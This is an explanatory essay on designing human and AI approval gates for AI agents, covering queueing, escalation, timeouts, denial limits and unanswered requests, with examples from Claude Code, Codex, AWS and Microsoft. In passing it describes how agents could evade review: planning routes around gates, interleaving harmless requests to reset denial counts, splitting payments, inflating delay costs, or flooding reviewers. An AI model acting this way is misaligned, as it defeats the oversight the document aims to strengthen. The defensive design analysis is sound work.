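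Reducing requests means losing the work the agents would have done. Telling the agents which actions the gate will hold can save some of that work, because they can plan around those actions. *SARC* argues that when a queue is saturated, halving the requests this way helps more than hiring. That is probably right for a large team, where one more person adds little capacity. With a single reviewer, hiring is slightly better, since a second reviewer cuts the average time from 30 minutes to six, while halving the requests cuts it to nine. Halving the requests may still be much cheaper. However, agents that plan around a gate need monitoring, because they may find routes that avoid review without being any safer.

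A limit on unreviewed work slows the agents automatically. Suppose the gate accepts no new requests while ten are open. At 11.5 requests an hour, standard queueing formulas give an average time from request to decision of about 26 minutes instead of two hours, with about 7% of requests turned away. The limit helps only if the agents drop those requests or switch to work that doesn't need approval. If they hold the requests and resubmit them later, the requests still wait, but nobody measures that delay.

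Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and peer review, makes a related point about limiting reviewers' hours. The backlog changes each period according to

new backlog = max(0, old backlog + newly admitted work − limit),

with everything measured in hours of review. The limit guarantees that reviewers are never overloaded, but not that the backlog stays small. If admitted work exceeds the limit on average, the backlog grows forever. Naito still sees an advantage, because people can see and argue about a growing backlog, whereas a decline in the quality of review can go unnoticed. To set the limit, Naito suggests comparing past workloads with error rates and staying below the point where errors start to rise.

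Naito also shows why hiring alone can't keep up with compound growth. If work grows 30% a year, it catches up with a doubled number of reviewers in 2.6 years. By the same calculation, if requests kept growing as fast as pull requests did at the company He and colleagues studied, they would catch up in only about eight months. A company is better placed than a patent office, though, because it can turn down its own agents, while the office has to accept applications from anyone.

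### Changing the order and grouping requests

Reviewers who can't answer every request quickly can answer the most important ones first. Suppose a fifth of the company's requests go to the front of the queue. The standard formula for priority queues gives them an average wait of ten minutes and the other requests 35. The overall average stays at 30 minutes because changing the order doesn't reduce the work. Low-priority requests wait longer as a result, and may wait indefinitely if volume rises. The gate should assign the priorities, because an agent could finish its task sooner by marking everything urgent.

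The riskiest request also may not be the most urgent. A €48,000 payment due on Friday is riskier than a software change due in twenty minutes, but it can wait. Reviewing requests in order of deadline gets more of them answered in time as long as the reviewer can keep up. It works badly when there are too many requests, because the reviewer keeps turning to those about to expire and makes the next ones late as well. A reasonable compromise is to order by deadline but reserve time early in the day for the riskiest requests, before the reviewer gets tired.

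Grouping similar requests saves the reviewer from switching between subjects and reveals patterns, such as five payments just below a threshold. But early requests have to wait for the group to fill. At ten requests an hour, filling a group of ten makes requests wait an average of 27 minutes. If the reviewer could then judge all ten in 30 minutes instead of 50, the average time to a decision would be about an hour, compared with about 30 minutes without grouping. At 11.5 requests an hour, it would still be about an hour, compared with about two hours without grouping. Grouping therefore suits queues that are already long and requests that can wait. The reviewer should still decide on each request separately, because with a button that approves all ten, they may read only the first.

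### Using an AI reviewer first

An automated first review can remove far more requests than any of these measures. Vorwerck reports that before Nuro adopted Claude Code's auto mode, one of its engineers built a prototype in which a small AI model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. In the running example, that would leave one request an hour and an average time to a decision of 5.5 minutes. But the remaining requests would probably be the hard ones. If each took 15 minutes to review, the average would be 20 minutes, so removing 90% of the requests would cut the delay by only a third.

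The published figures on throughput gains come from Anthropic. It reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, and Vorwerck says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic describes no randomised comparison behind the 25%, so teams that adopted auto mode may already have been more productive or had work that suited it better. The ninefold figure doesn't measure how much work Claude finishes.

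More pull requests also mean more code for somebody to review. According to Anthropic, an agent at Adobe builds and checks web pages in auto mode, so engineers receive finished pull requests. This replaces many small approvals with one larger review at the end. It may be a better use of the engineers' attention, but if they are already as stretched as the reviewers in He and colleagues' study, work will wait for the final review instead of for each approval.

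Bartolucci and Vivo work out when AI assistance can rescue an overloaded queue. What matters is the total human time each AI-handled item consumes, including the work of repairing any mistakes:

human time per AI-handled item = checking time + P(missed error) × repair time.

Suppose requests to the company's gate double to 20 an hour. At five minutes each, its one human reviewer would have 100 minutes of work every hour. If a request sent to the AI reviewer takes half a minute of the person's time and has a 1% chance of causing a 50-minute repair, it takes one minute of their time on average. The company then has to send more than half of its requests to the AI reviewer to bring the person's load below 60 minutes an hour. If the repair takes five hours, the average is 3.5 minutes, and the person has 70 minutes of work an hour even if every request goes to the AI reviewer. This assumes that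 the human reviewer also does the repairs, which is common in small teams.

AI assistance can lengthen the wait even when it saves time on average, because rare, long repairs hold up everything behind them. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes one hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, but the AI-assisted times vary much more. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand. This threshold comes from invented figures in a mathematical model, so it isn't a target for a real gate. An organisation can find its own threshold by recording the human time each request uses, including later repairs.

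The customers in Vorwerck's account kept some human review. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. At the healthcare company Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Since the AI reviewer handles the routine requests, these users can spend longer on the few they review themselves.

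## Passing a request to a fallback reviewer or the human owner

Even with a short queue, some requests will go to a reviewer who is ill or on a plane. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval workflows without time limits or escalation paths among common design mistakes, because the agent's work then stalls until the reviewer returns. If the organisation hasn't decided who takes over, the request's author also has a reason to look for whoever is most likely to approve it.

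### The order of reviewers and their time limits

A simple escalation procedure has four steps:

1. The gate sends the request to the first reviewer and starts a clock.
2. If that reviewer hasn't decided within the time limit, the gate sends the request to a fallback reviewer.
3. If the fallback reviewer doesn't decide in time, the gate sends it to the human owner, provided the owner is not an author of the request.
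4. If the owner doesn't answer either, the gate applies the organisation's rule for requests that nobody answers.

A denial at any step ends the procedure.

Suppose each of these people is available for 80% of requests, independently of the others. Of the 80 requests a day in the running example, the first reviewer would decide 64, the fallback reviewer about 13 and the owner two or three. Fewer than one a day would go unanswered.

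The time limits should come from the action's deadline, working backwards:

first reviewer's limit = time until the deadline − time to run the action − fallback reviewer's allowance − owner's allowance.

Suppose the invoice agent proposes the €48,000 payment at 10:00. The bank's cut-off for same-day payments is 16:00 and the payment takes five minutes to run, so it must be approved by 15:55. If the owner gets an hour to review the request, it must reach them by 14:55. If the fallback reviewer gets 90 minutes before that, it must reach them by 13:25, which leaves the first reviewer three hours and 25 minutes.

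The allowances should be based on records of how long people take to answer, and should be longer than the average. If decision times average 30 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, 37% of decisions would take longer than 30 minutes, and 5% would take longer than even 90 minutes.

When a software change is due in twenty minutes, there is no time to ask three people one after another. The gate can instead notify all three at once and act on the first decision, though this interrupts more people. The deadline, like a request's priority, has to come from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the bank's timetable.

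Existing products mostly set fixed time limits for approval. AWS's Multi-party approval, which protects certain sensitive operations on its cloud, allows 24 hours. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, through which staff request temporary administrator rights, also allows 24 hours, and customers can't change the limit. That may suit a request for an administrator's role, but it is too long for a payment due at 16:00. Fireblocks' *Approval and signing notification expiration* describes limits that vary with the action on its digital-asset platform. A transaction fails if it hasn't reached the blockchain within a set time, two hours by default, while approvals that need a quorum of administrators expire after seven days.

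The first reviewer should still be able to answer after the request has been passed on, since they may be halfway through checking it. But the fallback reviewer may then approve the request before the first reviewer finds a problem. If the fallback reviewer approves a payment at 13:40, and the first reviewer calls the supplier and denies it at 13:42, the money has already gone. The gate can reduce this risk by showing the fallback reviewer that a colleague has opened the request and may be working on it.

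### What each handover must preserve

A fallback reviewer has to meet the same independence conditions as the first reviewer. The gate should check these conditions for each request, because a colleague who had nothing to do with Monday's payments may have started the agent that is making Tuesday's. The fallback reviewer also needs the authority and knowledge to decide, and the history of the request so far.

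Letting an absent reviewer name their own replacement is convenient but makes these conditions harder to enforce. In My Access, Microsoft's portal for access requests, an approver can delegate their approvals for a set period. Microsoft originally let the approver choose any user, which could include someone whose requests they normally review. According to *Delegate approvals and access reviews in My Access (Preview)* (2026) on Entra Diff, a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, administrators can now restrict the choice, for example to the approver's direct manager.

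The delegation also covers only requests that arrive after the approver sets it up. If a manager falls ill at noon and names a delegate at one o'clock, the morning's requests stay with the manager. A delegate cannot pass approvals on to somebody else. This prevents requests from reaching a person nobody chose, but it leaves them stuck if the delegate is away too. An organisation can avoid both problems by keeping a list of fallback reviewers in the gate and applying it to every open request.

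Reviewers' authority is easier to check than their understanding of a request. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* explains that an approver doesn't have to hold any role. That is sensible because someone can judge a payment without having the power to make it, but it means the system doesn't test whether the approver understands the request. Practical 365's *Don’t Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight* reports that the default approvers for Microsoft's directory roles are its most senior administrators. They have the authority, but probably couldn't tell whether a supplier had really changed banks.

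The history should include the original request, the evidence, the people the gate has already contacted, and anything they found. AWS recommends saving the full context of a decision before notifying the reviewer, who can then open it in the same place they approve or deny the request. A replacement for a reviewer who didn't respond can safely see that reviewer's notes, such as "called the supplier at 11:20, no answer", because there is no earlier decision to copy, as there would be for the second of two independent approvers.

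Limits already placed on the action must also remain in force. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent to wait for their review before deploying, and the AI reviewer will block a deployment even if the agent believes the condition has been met. But Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, because the reviewer rereads the limits from the conversation at each check. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

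Finally, the gate must verify that the person who answered is the fallback reviewer. An administrator who controls staff accounts could reset an absent reviewer's password and vote in their place. To prevent this, AWS added a step to Multi-party approval in February 2026 that emails approvers a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes to complete a vote (AWS, 2026). The code adds little protection if the administrator can also read the approver's email.

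### When the owner gave the agent its task

The human owner is a natural last resort, since they are accountable for the agent and usually reachable. But in a small team, the owner is often the person who told the agent what to do. Suppose the head of accounts owns the invoice agent and asked it to clear every overdue invoice. If the €48,000 payment passes to them after two colleagues fail to answer, they would be approving their own request, which violates separation of duties.

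If each reviewer were available 80% of the time, the owner would decide about 640 requests in a year of 250 working days. A dishonest owner could decide many more by starting the agent when both colleagues were on leave. The rule "an independent reviewer approves every high-risk action, unless they are away" therefore gives much less protection against fraud than against accidents.

To prevent this, each time a request reaches the owner, the gate should check its record to see whether the owner started the task. If so, it can send the request to someone else, such as the owner's manager or the owner of another system. The manager has more authority but may share the owner's targets, while another system's owner is more detached but will know less about suppliers.

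The conflicted owner can't approve the request, but they can explain what they meant by "overdue" to whoever decides. They should also keep the power to deny it, because an author who denies a request is only withdrawing it, which can't cause an unapproved action.

Some firms have nobody else. A sole trader might pay an outside accountant to review large payments, or take them away from the agent and make them personally. Making them personally doesn't restore separation of duties, but it does at least require the trader to enter the details, and the log can record the payment as the trader's own act instead of an independently approved one.

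### Why silence is different from refusal

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a harmful action 10% of the time. If the first reviewer doesn't answer and the gate passes the request on, only the fallback reviewer makes a decision, so the chance of a wrong approval is still 10%. If the first reviewer denies it and the author can then try the fallback reviewer, the chance rises to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

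A third try raises the chance of approval to 27%. A gate that sends denied requests to another reviewer, as it would after a timeout, therefore becomes weaker with each reviewer added, even if all of them are equally careful.

The 19% figure assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the chance that at least one reviewer approves is 0.19 − 0.09*r*, which is 14.5% when *r* is 0.5. Shared blind spots make second tries less dangerous only because the second reviewer is more likely to repeat the first one's decision.

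Denials are sometimes wrong, which is a reason to allow appeals. If each reviewer wrongly denies 2% of legitimate requests, a second try cuts that to 0.04%. It is better to require two new approvals to overturn a denial. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions, the chance that one gets through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10.9%, and 96% of appeals for legitimate requests still succeed. Reviewers hearing an appeal should know the reason for the denial. An author who has new evidence or has changed the action can submit a new request that links to the old one.

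A reviewer may also leave a request open because something about it bothers them, so a missing answer can be a sign of harm. If the first reviewer fails to answer 10% of ordinary requests but 30% of harmful ones, a harmful request is three times as likely to reach the fallback reviewer as an ordinary one. An action that started with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful then has about a 3-in-1,000 chance when it reaches the fallback reviewer. This is another reason to show who has opened the request.

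The gate's records should distinguish a rejection from a lack of response, even if both block the action. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* counts expired sessions and approvers who don't respond as rejections. That is safe, but a manager who saw only the number of rejections couldn't tell whether the agents were proposing bad actions or the approvers were unavailable. AWS's monthly report to administrators does count expired requests separately.

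### How many approvals to require

An organisation can protect itself against absence by naming more reviewers than it needs. If a gate needs *k* approvals from *n* reviewers, and each is available with probability *a*, the chance that enough are available is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. For two of three reviewers at 80% availability, the chance that exactly two are available is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The chance that all three are available is 51.2%, which makes 89.6% in total.

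The table also shows how often the gate would make mistakes if every reviewer answered and the gate counted only approvals. Each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions and wrongly denies 2% of legitimate ones, and all the probabilities are independent.

| Approvals needed | Enough reviewers available | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 10% | 2% |
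| 1 of 2 | 96% | 19% | 0.04% |
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 1% | 4% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring both of two reviewers is the safest of these rules, but more than a third of requests would be missing at least one reviewer. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise. Compared with using a single reviewer, it leaves requests without enough reviewers about half as often and results in fewer than a third as many harmful actions being approved.

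The gate is even safer if it asks two reviewers, brings in the third only to replace one who is silent, and treats any denial as final. Enough reviewers are still available 89.6% of the time, but only 1% of harmful actions get through, because nobody can use the third reviewer to outvote a denial. However, 4% of legitimate actions are denied, as under the two-of-two rule, so this suits large payments better than routine code changes. The same change to the one-of-two rule keeps its availability at 96% and cuts wrong approvals from 19% to 10%.

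Without that change, adding reviewers to the pool makes harmful actions more likely to be approved. When two of five reviewers must approve, enough reviewers are available 99.3% of the time, but 8.1% of harmful actions get two approvals. AWS allows teams of three to 20 approvers and requires at least two approvals. In a team of 20 with that minimum, 61% of harmful actions would get two approvals if everyone answered and denials didn't end the vote. The threshold should therefore rise with the size of the team.

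The availability figures are probably too high, because people tend to be away at the same time. Suppose a company closes for 5% of the year, and each reviewer's overall availability is still 80%. The chance of finding at least one of two reviewers falls from 96% to 92.6%, so the share of requests without a reviewer nearly doubles. Adding more reviewers with the same closure days could not raise that chance above 95%, so a reviewer in another country, with different holidays, would help more than a third person in the same office.

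### How AWS and Microsoft deal with missing approvers

AWS relies mainly on spare approvers. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three people per team, so a team that needs two approvals can still approve requests when one member is unavailable. The operation runs automatically with the requester's permissions if enough members approve it within 24 hours, and otherwise doesn't run. Because an approval may come almost a day after the request, the approver should check that the operation still makes sense.

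AWS also tries to find unavailable approvers before anyone needs them. It classes approvers as inactive if they haven't responded in two or more sessions or can no longer sign in. *Team health for Multi-party approval* warns that a team can become unhealthy if an approver hasn't responded to a session in 90 days. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to send a test request to check that approvers are reachable (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026).

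These warnings matter because a team with too many absentees can't approve replacements. An administrator can't replace approvers without the team's approval, which stops a dishonest administrator from filling the team with friends. But if two members of a two-of-three team leave the company, the remaining member can't approve their replacements alone. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the organisation can then send AWS Support a new list of approvers and a statement of the business impact, and AWS decides whether to allow the recovery. This is a rare example of a final fallback outside the organisation, but a support ticket is unlikely to be resolved in time for an urgent action.

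Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management uses the decision of whichever approver responds first, so a request can be decided as long as one approver is available, and a second approver can't overturn a denial. Nobody can approve their own request. After 24 hours without a decision, the requester has to submit a new request. Microsoft recommends choosing at least two approvers. If each were independently available 80% of the time, two approvers would cover 96% of requests.

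In Microsoft's separate system for granting access to groups and applications, a fallback approver receives a request if the system can't find the requester's manager in the staff directory, according to *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package*. A manager on holiday is still in the directory, so requests awaiting their approval don't go to the fallback approver. To cover holidays, an administrator has to turn on escalation, which forwards unanswered requests to alternate approvers, as *Request process and email notifications in entitlement management* explains. An organisation that set up only the fallback approver might wrongly think it had covered absences.

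Both companies designed these systems for occasional requests from staff. An agent that submits ten requests an hour would need much shorter limits.

### What Codex and Claude Code do

In Codex and Claude Code, the first reviewer is usually an AI model and the fallback is the user. Both products have to handle a reviewer that keeps refusing and one that doesn't answer.

When Codex's Auto-review denies an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. OpenAI reports that, in its internal use, the agent found an acceptable approach after more than half of denials. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

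OpenAI reports a timeout separately from a denial, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Daniel Vaughan's *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), an independent blog post, notes that the two looked the same to users until a fix in April 2026. The causes it lists for failed reviews include dropped network connections and conversations too long for the reviewer to read, neither of which is related to whether the action is dangerous.

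OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 doesn't specify whether an action runs after a timeout. Aident's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found*, a vendor's blog post, refers to actions that fail closed when the reviewer model is missing, which is weak evidence that an action doesn't run after a timeout either. The documentation also doesn't specify what happens when a turn stops and no user is there. An organisation that runs Codex overnight should test both cases.

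In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Customers can't change these limits.

Anthropic has changed how Claude Code handles blocked actions when the user is absent. Anthropic's earlier article on building auto mode said that Claude Code would end an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The agent can then finish more of the job, but a persistent agent also has more time to find a way around the block.

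Claude Code also blocks an action if its AI reviewer returns no verdict. When Anthropic's server does the reviewing, Claude Code stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the run is unattended, it ends with an error, according to Anthropic. If Claude Code runs the reviewer itself and the conversation is too long for the reviewer, a user who is present gets an ordinary permission prompt.

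| Event | Codex | Claude Code with a user present | Claude Code unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denial | Agent seeks a safer route or asks the user | Agent gets the reason and can try another route | Same |
| Repeated denials | Turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 | User decides after 3 in a row or 20 in the session | Action doesn't run, agent continues |
| No verdict | Agent learns that a timeout isn't a denial | Action doesn't run, and the turn stops after 10 in a row under server review | Action doesn't run, and the run ends after 10 in a row under server review |

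Sometimes a separate safety filter prevents Claude Code's AI reviewer from reading the conversation. Claude Code then blocks the action, but tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and doesn't count the block towards the limits. Earlier versions did count it, so a few such failures could have returned the user to manual approval even though the reviewer had found nothing wrong.

The limits are useful but loose. Codex resets its count of consecutive denials after any review that isn't a denial, so an agent could keep the count down by putting a harmless request between two harmful ones. If each harmful attempt had an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be 65% after ten attempts and 88% after 20. The attempts wouldn't actually be independent, because the same reviewer would be judging similar actions. Still, a gate for payments should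 probably stop at the first denial.

An agent should rarely reach a limit on denials by chance. If 1% of reviews end in denial, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and denials are independent, the chance that three given reviews in a row all end in denial is one in a million. A stopped turn therefore suggests either that the agent keeps attempting actions the reviewer denies or that the sandbox boundary is in the wrong place.

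Both products also let the user appeal a denial. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action, but Auto-review still checks the retry and may deny it again. In Claude Code, the user can clear many blocks by stating specifically what they want. A message allowing a force-push, for example, has to name the branch. The user can't override the rules Anthropic calls hard denials, which by default include a rule against sending private data outside the organisation. To take an action these rules block, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

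### Whether a tired person is a weaker fallback

Claude Code's fallback passes a decision from an AI reviewer to a person. In Anthropic's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%, and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the testers had made the final decision on every command that auto mode blocked, the catch rate would have fallen from 89% to 13%.

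That is a worst case, because Claude Code passes the decision to the user only after repeated blocks, and a user who normally sees few prompts may pay more attention to one that interrupts the work. The testers also had no warning that another reviewer had blocked the command. Anthropic didn't measure how people respond to such a warning, so the catch rate of the actual fallback is unknown.

The user also knows what they meant to authorise, while the AI reviewer has to infer it. Most blocked actions are safe, so someone has to be able to let them through. Falling back to the user makes sense for a question such as "Are these three jobs yours?", but much less for "Is this command dangerous?", which the AI reviewer has already answered.

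The confirmation prompt can show why the AI reviewer refused and ask the user to type the name of what they are about to delete, instead of offering a button they are used to clicking. For the most harmful actions, a block should stand until a person other than the user has reviewed it, because the user helped create the request.

During an outage of the AI reviewer, every request needs another reviewer. If all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot had gone to the user, the user would soon have been as tired as Anthropic's testers. Claude Code avoids this by blocking unreviewed actions during an outage, although a user can switch to manual approval. An organisation that needs work to continue would do better to send people only the urgent requests and hold the rest until the AI reviewer is working again.

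For clear dangers, the evidence even supports the reverse, with an AI reviewer standing in for a person who is asleep or has already answered 50 prompts. Microsoft doesn't let software accounts approve requests in Privileged Identity Management, but Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* describes a setting that lets AI agents and other software accounts do so. An organisation that turns this setting on should make sure that the approving agent isn't also making requests.

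Another AI model can also replace an unavailable reviewer model, but it may be less independent. If Claude Code's usual reviewer model isn't available from the customer's provider, the software normally uses the model running the session, so the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent. Aident warns Codex users against a similar substitution, where a company's network silently redirects review requests to its ordinary chat model. The review log should record which model made each decision, because otherwise nobody would notice the substitution.

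## Deciding what happens when nobody answers

Sometimes the first reviewer, the fallback reviewer and the human owner all fail to answer. The gate can then keep waiting, deny the request, do a smaller and reversible part of it, run it after a notice period unless someone objects, or let a person run it under an emergency override. AWS recommends falling back to a safe default, but what counts as safe depends on the action. Doing nothing is usually safe when the action is a payment, but not when a driverless car has stopped in a junction.

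### What each outcome gives up

| Outcome | What the organisation gives up | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | A decision, and progress | Work with no deadline, such as deleting old archives |
| Deny | Progress on legitimate work | Payments, deletions and permission changes |
| Do a smaller, reversible part | Some of the progress | Actions that divide cleanly, such as switching off a faulty feature before repairing it |
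| Run after notice unless someone objects | Independent approval | Minor actions whose timing the author doesn't control |
| Use an emergency override | The usual approval beforehand | Actions where delay does more harm than a mistake would |

Waiting and denying both keep unapproved actions from running. Denial is usually better, because the agent gets a definite answer and can report that the work is undone, and the author can resubmit the request in the morning. An endless wait can leave a request unresolved. CircleCI, whose software builds and deploys code, lets customers approve a held job for 90 days. After that nobody can approve it, but it doesn't close automatically, and the customer has to ask support staff to cancel it, according to CircleCI's *Time-Limit for Approval/Hold Job*.

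Doing part of the action preserves the safety guarantee only if that part would not have needed approval by itself. For example, the invoice agent could enter the €48,000 payment in the bank's system as a draft, so that the manager only has to release it the next day. The organisation should define the permitted part in advance. If the agent chose the part itself, it could split one large payment into five small ones that don't need approval.

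Running an action after a notice period gives up the guarantee of independent approval, since nobody has to read the notice. If someone sees the notice in time for 80% of requests and objects to half of the dangerous ones they see, 40% of dangerous actions are caught. The rate will be much lower if the notice goes only to the three people who have just failed to answer, so it should go to a wider group. If the organisation would be content to run an action this way, the action probably belonged in the notice tier from the start.

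### Two actions with the same expected harm

The earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile also shows when to wait for one. An action is worth holding if the harm the reviewer would prevent, *p* × *L* × *c*, is greater than the cost of the delay plus the reviewer's time. Suppose nobody answers a request to pay a supplier or to install a security patch one evening, and the next reviewer arrives in the morning.

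| | Payment | Security patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 0.5% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of waiting overnight | $300 | $40,000 |
| What to do | Hold until morning | Run under the emergency override |

Delaying the payment might incur a late fee and annoy the supplier. Delaying the patch leaves open a hole that attackers are already using. If the chance of a $1 million break-in overnight is 4%, the expected loss from waiting until morning is $40,000.

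With a 50% catch rate, holding the payment costs $300 and leaves $500 of expected harm. The total is $800, ignoring the few dollars of the reviewer's time, compared with $1,000 for running it without review. Holding the patch would cost $40,500. Even a perfect reviewer could save only $1,000 by examining it, so no improvement in review would justify the wait.

The patch decision is also much less sensitive to errors in the estimates than the payment decision. It would change only if waiting actually cost less than $500, rather than the estimated $40,000. The payment decision would change if waiting cost more than $500, rather than the estimated $300, so someone should look up the late fee. These figures should not come from the agent, which could exaggerate the cost of delay to get its request through.

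The payment is worth holding only if the reviewer catches at least 30% of dangerous actions. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, would prevent only $136 of expected harm. But unanswered requests may be riskier than average. If the chance of harm is three times as high, as in the earlier example, the expected harm rises to $3,000 for both the payment and the patch. The payment is then worth holding if the reviewer catches at least 10% of dangerous actions, while the patch's expected harm is still far below $40,000.

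The same figures show how long the gate should keep trying to reach someone. If the cost of waiting builds up evenly over a 15-hour night, holding the payment costs $20 an hour and holding the patch costs about $2,670 an hour. If a review saves $500, it is worth holding the payment for up to 25 hours, but the patch for only 11 minutes. The gate therefore has to try to reach all three reviewers about the patch within those 11 minutes.

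A temporary measure can make waiting cheaper. If the company blocked outside traffic to the vulnerable feature and this removed 90% of the risk, waiting would still cost $4,000, so the patch should go ahead. Holding the patch would become the better choice only if the block removed almost 99% of the risk. The block would also leave customers without the feature overnight.

### Why silence should not count as approval

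If a rule approved the payment whenever nobody answered, the chance of harm would rise above 0.5%. When requests arrive at random, three reviewers who are each available 80% of the time leave only 0.8% of them unanswered. But a fraudster can submit a payment at 2 a.m. on a public holiday, when the chance that nobody answers is close to 100%.

An author can also prevent an answer by flooding the reviewer with requests. If the only reviewer handles 12 requests an hour in order of arrival, 24 harmless requests will keep them busy for two hours. A harmful request submitted just afterwards would run unread under a rule that approves anything still unanswered after an hour. If the rule denies unanswered requests instead, the flood won't get the harmful request approved, but it will still delay everyone else's work.

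An agent that works through the night submits many of its requests while people are asleep, so a rule meant for rare absences would apply to much of its work, even if the agent is honest.

A deployment job protected only by GitHub's wait timer can run without anyone reviewing it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an administrator can set a delay of one minute to 30 days, which starts when someone triggers the job. If someone triggers such a job at 2 a.m. on a Sunday with a three-hour delay, it will run at 5 a.m. If the administrator also requires a reviewer, the job can't run until the delay has ended and a reviewer has approved it.

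Going ahead with an action when nobody answers is easier to defend if its author doesn't control the timing, as with a monthly renewal on a fixed date. An organisation can also count only a reviewer's on-duty hours towards the deadline, and require someone to confirm that they have seen the notice. Silence from a person who has read the notice is at least weak evidence that they don't object.

### How to hold a request safely

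A request that waits overnight may outlast the program that submitted it. The gate should therefore keep a record that survives a restart, containing the exact action, its evidence, its deadline and the list of people contacted. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a framework for business agents that saves each held action in a checkpoint and, after a restart, rebuilds the task from that checkpoint alone.

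The framework also attaches a key to each task so that it can recognise a repeated action. Without the key, a restart after the bank accepted the €48,000 but before the agent recorded it could lead to a second payment. Tools in the framework support a dry run, which previews an action without carrying it out. A gate could run this preview while it waits, to give the morning's reviewer more evidence.

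Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its platform, describes a wait that can last for months without keeping the agent running. Its example holds an expense claim for seven days, after which the developer can escalate or reject it. The sample code for this case stops with an error if no approval arrived.

The guide's basic sample leaves out that check and processes the expense. If an expired wait returns an empty result, as the other sample assumes, the basic one would process the claim after seven days without a response. Anyone who copies it should let a test request expire to check whether this happens. Cloudflare's sample audit table also accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so a developer would need to add an entry for expired requests.

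While one action is held for review, the agent should continue work that doesn't depend on it. The invoice agent can process other suppliers' invoices, but it shouldn't mark the held one as paid. A held action also shouldn't lock shared records, because one unanswered request could then block the work of people who aren't involved in it.

Every held request also needs an expiry date. Under GitHub's *Actions limits*, a workflow (an automated series of jobs) can wait up to 30 days for approval of a deployment. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* adds that a job still unapproved after 30 days fails automatically, so an unanswered request is denied. GitHub also cancels any workflow after 35 days, including time spent waiting. A workflow with two approval steps could therefore run out of time even if each answer took only 18 days.

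Limits this long may suit software that changes slowly, but the facts behind a request can change sooner. If there is a 2% chance each day that something important changes, the chance that a request is out of date is 13% after seven days and 45% after 30. In *Auto-Expire long-pending SSA Approvals*, Hemo asks the software company Port to add an expiry date for this reason. A commenter there says that a manager who approves an old deployment can release old code, and mentions approval requests that are a year old.

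The materials an action needs may also expire before the request does. In CircleCI, a job can depend on a workspace of saved files, which lasts 15 days. If someone approves the request on day 20, the approval is valid but the jobs that follow it fail. The request should expire on the earliest of three dates: the action's deadline, the day its materials expire and the day the facts behind it are likely to be out of date.

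Finally, the gate should recheck the facts after a late approval and before the action runs. Suppose the manager approves the €48,000 payment on Thursday, but a clerk already paid the invoice by hand on Tuesday. The hash still matches because the payment instruction hasn't changed. A key that detects repeated actions won't catch the duplicate either, because the clerk's payment didn't go through the agent. The gate has to check in the accounts system that the invoice is still unpaid and that the supplier's bank details are the same as when the manager saw them. If either fact has changed, the gate should cancel the approval and require a new request.

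Cloudflare's method for resuming code makes this check more important. When a reviewer approves a held call, the system runs the agent's code again but takes the results of earlier calls from its log. This prevents the agent from repeating finished steps, but if the agent looked up a bank balance before a three-day wait, the code resumes with the old balance.

### What NIST and HIPAA allow in an emergency

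An emergency override lets someone act without the usual approval, provided the system logs the action and somebody reviews it afterwards. NIST's *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, includes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs. An older wording, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, made a flat exception to this requirement when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response.

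Under the newer, more cautious text, Revision 5.1, organisations "consider the risk" of requiring two approvals in such cases. A chemical plant could still let one operator shut a leaking valve, but it should decide this beforehand and be able to explain why.

Neither wording mentions financial loss, so the passage on dual authorisation doesn't clearly cover the $40,000 patch. A separate NIST control, the audited override, fits better. The organisation defines the conditions under which it applies and the roles it applies to. NIST's examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical missions or business functions, such as an attack that could shut down a company's ordering system.

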